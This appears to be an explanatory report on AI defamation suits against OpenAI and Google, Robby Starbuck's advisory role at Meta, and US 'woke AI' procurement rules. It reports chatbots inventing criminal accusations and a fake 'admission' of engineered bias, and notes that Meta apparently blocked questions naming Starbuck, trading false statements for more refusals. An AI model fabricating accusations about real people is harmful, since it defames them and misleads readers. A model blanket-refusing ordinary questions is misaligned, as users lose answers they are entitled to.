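OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025, three weeks after Starbuck sued Meta. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the case began when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links. When he tried again, it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had embezzled money from a foundation.

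Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, each enough to end the case:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he realized within 90 minutes that this accusation was false.
- Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer was probably false.
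- Walters could not recover damages, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

Walters' lawyer had argued that a careful person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes.

Starbuck's case against Meta was stronger in several respects than Walters's case against OpenAI. Starbuck told Meta about the falsehoods before the six conversations, while Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. Starbuck also claimed lost business and emotional distress, and asked for more than $5 million. However, he only inferred that Meta AI had caused some of the losses. For example, he said that insurers had refused to cover him because of its answers.

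Other parts of the ruling would have helped Meta. Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Cason seems to treat efforts to reduce hallucinations as ruling out actual malice. If other courts agreed, Meta could have pointed to its "enhancements". Goldman also thinks the case was too weak to offer many lessons. Tedone (2026), a reputation lawyer writing a year after the ruling, expects harder cases where people rely on a false answer or spread it widely. She also doubts that disclaimers will count for as much as people trust chatbots more.

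### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in the same Delaware court in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and a shooting. Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone they misled, according to Brittain's (2025) Reuters report, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

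Adams ruled at a much earlier stage than Cason did. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether the plaintiff could win, even if that is unlikely. Adams had only the complaint and the lawyers' arguments, while Cason had both sides' evidence, including testimony from OpenAI's expert that Walters did not rebut.

This greatly affected how Adams treated the claims. Starbuck said he had written to Google's legal department before the 22 statements, but nobody had given her the letters. She accepted that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible. She also accepted that false statements about him might have reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the chatbot for this figure while claiming that it habitually produced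 false statements.

Starbuck alleged a political motive in the Google case, which he had not done in the Meta case. He said Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

The supposed admission is poor evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to its makers' private intentions and can fabricate admissions as well as accusations. Volokh, in Reason (2025), called such statements "red herrings". He took the notice allegations more seriously, because continuing to publish a claim after executives and lawyers knew it was false might show actual malice.

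Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. She also did not decide what effect disclaimers have, or whose knowledge within an AI company counts as the company's own. Starbuck still has to prove that the 22 statements reached other people, which Adams acknowledged could be difficult.

The ruling suggests that Starbuck would probably have survived a motion to dismiss by Meta. The same lenient standard would have applied, and his complaint included dated screenshots, a named recipient and a copy of his letter. But winning would have been much harder. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* (2024) reported that Cason had also refused to dismiss Walters' case, 16 months before she ruled against him. At trial Starbuck would have needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and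 Meta could have responded with testimony about its attempts to fix the problem.

Adams's decision allowed the Google case to proceed to discovery. The case was still pending in mid-September 2026, when Calvert discussed Starbuck's theory of actual malice in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026).

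## What Starbuck's adviser role involved and how people responded

On 8 August 2025, Meta and Starbuck announced that they had settled his defamation suit over Meta AI's false statements about him and that he would become a consultant to Meta. In a joint statement, Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said they had resolved the matter "to our mutual satisfaction" and would work together "in the coming months".

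According to the statement, this work was meant to address ideological and political bias and to reduce the risk that Meta AI hallucinates. The statement did not mention refusals, which can increase when a company tries to reduce hallucinations. Meta had apparently blocked typed questions that named Starbuck. If it did the same for everyone at risk of a false accusation, the chatbot would make fewer false statements but refuse far more often.

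### The terms of the role

Starbuck was to work with Meta's Product Policy team and support its existing efforts to address bias and hallucinations, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. At technology companies, such teams usually write the rules for what a product may do, while engineers build and train it.

Some headlines made the job sound bigger than it was. Starbuck was an outside consultant, but CNN's headline used the phrase "joins Meta", which suggests a staff position. Neither Meta nor Starbuck said that he would run the training of Meta's models, approve new versions or overrule anyone. He could still have influenced how the model answers if the policy team helped write the rules for ranking answers in post-training and adopted one of his suggestions. Nobody has said whether this happened.

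Duffy reports in CNN's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta declined to comment on the financial terms, whether it was paying Starbuck for his advice, or whether it had other advisers of this kind. When CNBC asked Starbuck about money, he said the big focus was "really fixing this". The joint statement also leaves out how long the role would last, what Meta would let him see, and whether Meta had to act on his advice.

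### What is known of the work

Starbuck told CNBC he had talked with Meta's managers and engineers about how they train AI models, according to Eulerpool's *Meta agrees with Robby Starbuck on collaboration for politically neutral AI* (2025). He gave that interview on the day of the settlement, so the talks came before the work promised in the statement. He told Fox he was focused on fairness and on making sure Meta used "the highest quality training materials", and that the results could become an industry standard. In a post on X, he said he would say more "after we complete our work".

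No public account of Starbuck's work as an adviser seems to have appeared. There is no public record of a change to Llama or Meta AI that either side traced to his advice, and no report from 2026 that shows whether the role continued. The phrases "in the coming months" and "complete our work" both suggest a temporary arrangement, which may have ended. He may have given advice that was never made public, since companies rarely publish what consultants tell them and settlements often include confidentiality terms.

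The joint statement said that "since engaging on these important issues with Robby", Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving Meta AI's accuracy and reducing political bias. Meta and Starbuck offered no test results, examples or dates to support this.

The word "since" also leaves the cause open, because it means only that the progress came after the two sides began talking. *Meta Enlists Conservative Influencer Robby Starbuck to Advise on AI Bias*, on the news summary site Particle.news, took the statement to mean that the collaboration had already improved accuracy. But Meta AI had switched to Llama 4 since Starbuck's first complaint, and a better model could account for all of the progress.

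The Brookings quizzes showed no sign of a rightward shift in Llama. Brookings must have finished them after the settlement, because it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chatbot released in late September 2025. Starbuck had therefore not visibly changed Llama's politics by then, though quizzes like these could easily miss a small change. They also did not test whether Meta AI had stopped inventing facts about people.

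### The objections to Starbuck

Particle.news reported doubts about Starbuck's suitability because he has no technical expertise in AI, but it named no critics. He directed music videos before becoming an activist. How much his lack of expertise matters depends on what Meta wanted from him. People can notice a slanted answer without training in machine learning, and the American study of political slant relied on ordinary people's judgments. But the study combined thousands of judgments on the same questions, which one adviser cannot do. Technical expertise matters more for fixing hallucinations. Starbuck could show Meta that its chatbot kept making false claims about him, but engineers would need to find a fix that works for every wording of a question.

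Others objected that Meta had asked a partisan to help judge neutrality. Starbuck had campaigned against companies' DEI programs, climate policies and support for Pride marches. He told Fox that he wanted no American "of any political stripe" to face ideological bias, but also that he would be "a voice for conservatives" in the role.

A partisan reviewer may report only the errors that hurt his own side. Suppose a model gives 100 slanted answers, 60 favouring the left and 40 favouring the right. If a conservative reviewer reports the 60 and Meta fixes them all, the remaining 40 all favour the right. Meta's measure of strong political lean ignores direction, so it could show a large improvement. A progressive reviewer working alone could cause the same problem in reverse.

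The third objection concerns Starbuck's own accuracy. The Advocate's *Meta appoints anti-DEI and anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck* lists several of his claims. He suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine had killed the actor Matthew Perry, whose autopsy attributed his death to ketamine. He and his wife made a documentary that blamed toxic chemicals for children identifying as LGBTQ, and he endorsed the unsupported idea that transgender people transition to assault women in public bathrooms.

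In an investigation published on 12 October 2025, the Guardian examined Starbuck's claims about vaccines, shootings and transgender people. Critics of his role included the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an LGBTQ advocacy group, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, which monitors the far right.

This is the most serious of the three objections, because one of the role's two aims was to make Meta AI more accurate. It applies more to some items on The Advocate's list than to others, since the cause of Perry's death is a matter of fact, while Starbuck's remark that displaying pride flags amounts to "grooming and indoctrination" is largely a hostile opinion. Starbuck's own mistakes would do little harm if he only reported false statements and Meta's staff checked each one. But his judgment of what is true would matter a great deal if he helped choose training materials, as his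 comment to Fox could be taken to mean.

### The case for conservative reviewers

Starbuck responded to the charge of partisanship by saying he wanted fairness for everyone. He had told CNN the year before that companies should stay "neutral" on social issues, and he described his campaigns as holding companies accountable when they depend on conservative customers. These replies don't address the criticism of his factual claims, and he did not respond to CNN's request for comment on the new role.

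A better argument for Starbuck's appointment than his own is that the people who write and rank training answers may share assumptions they don't notice, and someone who disagrees with them is more likely to spot a loaded phrase or a missing argument. Raters from both parties saw a left lean in most models, which somewhat supports this argument. A company that took the finding seriously would have good reason to ask conservatives to review its models' answers.

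However, this argument supports including conservatives among the reviewers, not relying on Starbuck alone. A mixed group could rate the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and Meta could then see where members from opposing sides agreed. Meta may have had such a group, since it would not say whether it worked with other advisers. If it did, the objection to using one partisan is much weaker. It would still be fair to ask why Meta chose someone with Starbuck's record on factual claims, and the most likely answer is that he had sued the company.

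### Whether Meta was courting the Trump administration

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute had already accused Meta of using Llama 4 to win the Trump administration's favour. The settlement revived that accusation because it came after several changes at Meta that pleased conservatives.

In January 2025 Meta ended its DEI policies. It also made Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, its head of policy, and added Dana White, the chief executive of the fighting league UFC and an ally of Trump, to its board. On 7 January it loosened its rules on political speech in the name of "open expression", according to GCN's *Meta AI appoints right-wing influencer Robby Starbuck as bias advisor*. GLAAD replied that Meta was letting people target LGBTQ people, women and immigrants. Meta also dropped its partnerships with outside fact-checkers, whom the right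 had accused of bias, though Duffy notes that there was no evidence for this. Duffy describes these changes as a broader ideological shift to the right.

The Verge reported that Meta also paid $25 million in 2025 to settle Trump's 2021 lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. Then, on 23 July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, and Meta settled with Starbuck 16 days later.

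Meta published its claims about Llama 4 in April, so it cannot have been responding to an order Trump signed in July, though it could have guessed what the new administration wanted. Sixteen days is a short time to negotiate a settlement, and the joint statement suggests that the two sides had been talking for some time. The order may have made a deal more attractive, but it probably did not start the talks.

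Meta had other reasons to settle. The suit could have exposed internal messages about why the company had blocked Starbuck's name, and a trial would have kept the chatbot's false accusations in the news. Starbuck also had a large following and a record of organizing boycotts, so Meta might have wanted to avoid a fight with him under any president. According to his complaint, Meta's head of public policy asked him for help before he sued. If that account is accurate, the request also suggests that Meta was seeking goodwill among conservatives, which is not quite the same as seeking favours from the government.

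Politics probably played some part, because so many of Meta's actions went in the same direction within eight months. Kaplan, the policy chief, also put his name to the joint statement, which fits that explanation. But a company could make the same choices to keep conservative users, to avoid lawsuits, or because its leaders had come to agree with the criticism. Proving that Meta settled to please the administration would take internal messages or testimony from the people who decided, and none are public.

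### The order on "woke AI" and its later rules

The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers what the government buys. It does not regulate what Meta AI tells the public, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. He told agencies to buy only LLMs that developers had built according to two principles:

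- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

These closely match the two aims of Starbuck's role, and the order singles out DEI, the target of his campaigns. But the order does not mention Meta, and similar complaints about AI were already common among conservatives.

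In a memo of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies that want more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and Vought gives paired political prompts as an example.

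A vendor offering Llama 4 could therefore meet the minimum without explaining Meta's three figures on political bias, but an agency could ask for the details Meta withheld in April 2025. Vought exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, though he advises agencies to check those too. He does not define such a licence, so it is unclear whether Meta's terms for Llama qualify.

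Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the clause's first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Will (2026) described the final version in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

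| Version | What the contractor must do | Treatment of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows the principles | Forbids favouring ideological dogma and names DEI as an example |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" that the model follows the principles | Forbids favouring ideological dogma without naming DEI |
| Final clause, effective 19 October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | Drops the ban on building in partisan judgments |

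The March draft would also have stopped a model from refusing a government request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but GSA removed this provision in June. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the points in dispute.

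The final wording requires less of companies, but the government kept considerable power. It can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any significant change that makes a model's answers materially more biased. The June draft did not require GSA to reveal its tests in advance, so companies, much like readers of Meta's April announcement, would have received a verdict on bias without being able to check how the tester defined it. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the clause may change again.

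### The dispute in late 2026

Vice President JD Vance renewed the accusation in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said the makers of nearly every major AI model hold progressive and secular views and build them into the model's answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) reports that he also called this bias a threat to free speech.

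Meta blamed the left lean on the text available on the internet. Vance goes further and blames the developers' own politics. Some studies find the left lean that both describe, but they don't show that anyone put it there on purpose.

Molloy (2026) responded four days later in The New Republic with *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. She accused Vance of making a possible exception for the one person "who's been caught doing it", apparently Elon Musk, who had promised to fix a Grok answer he disliked.
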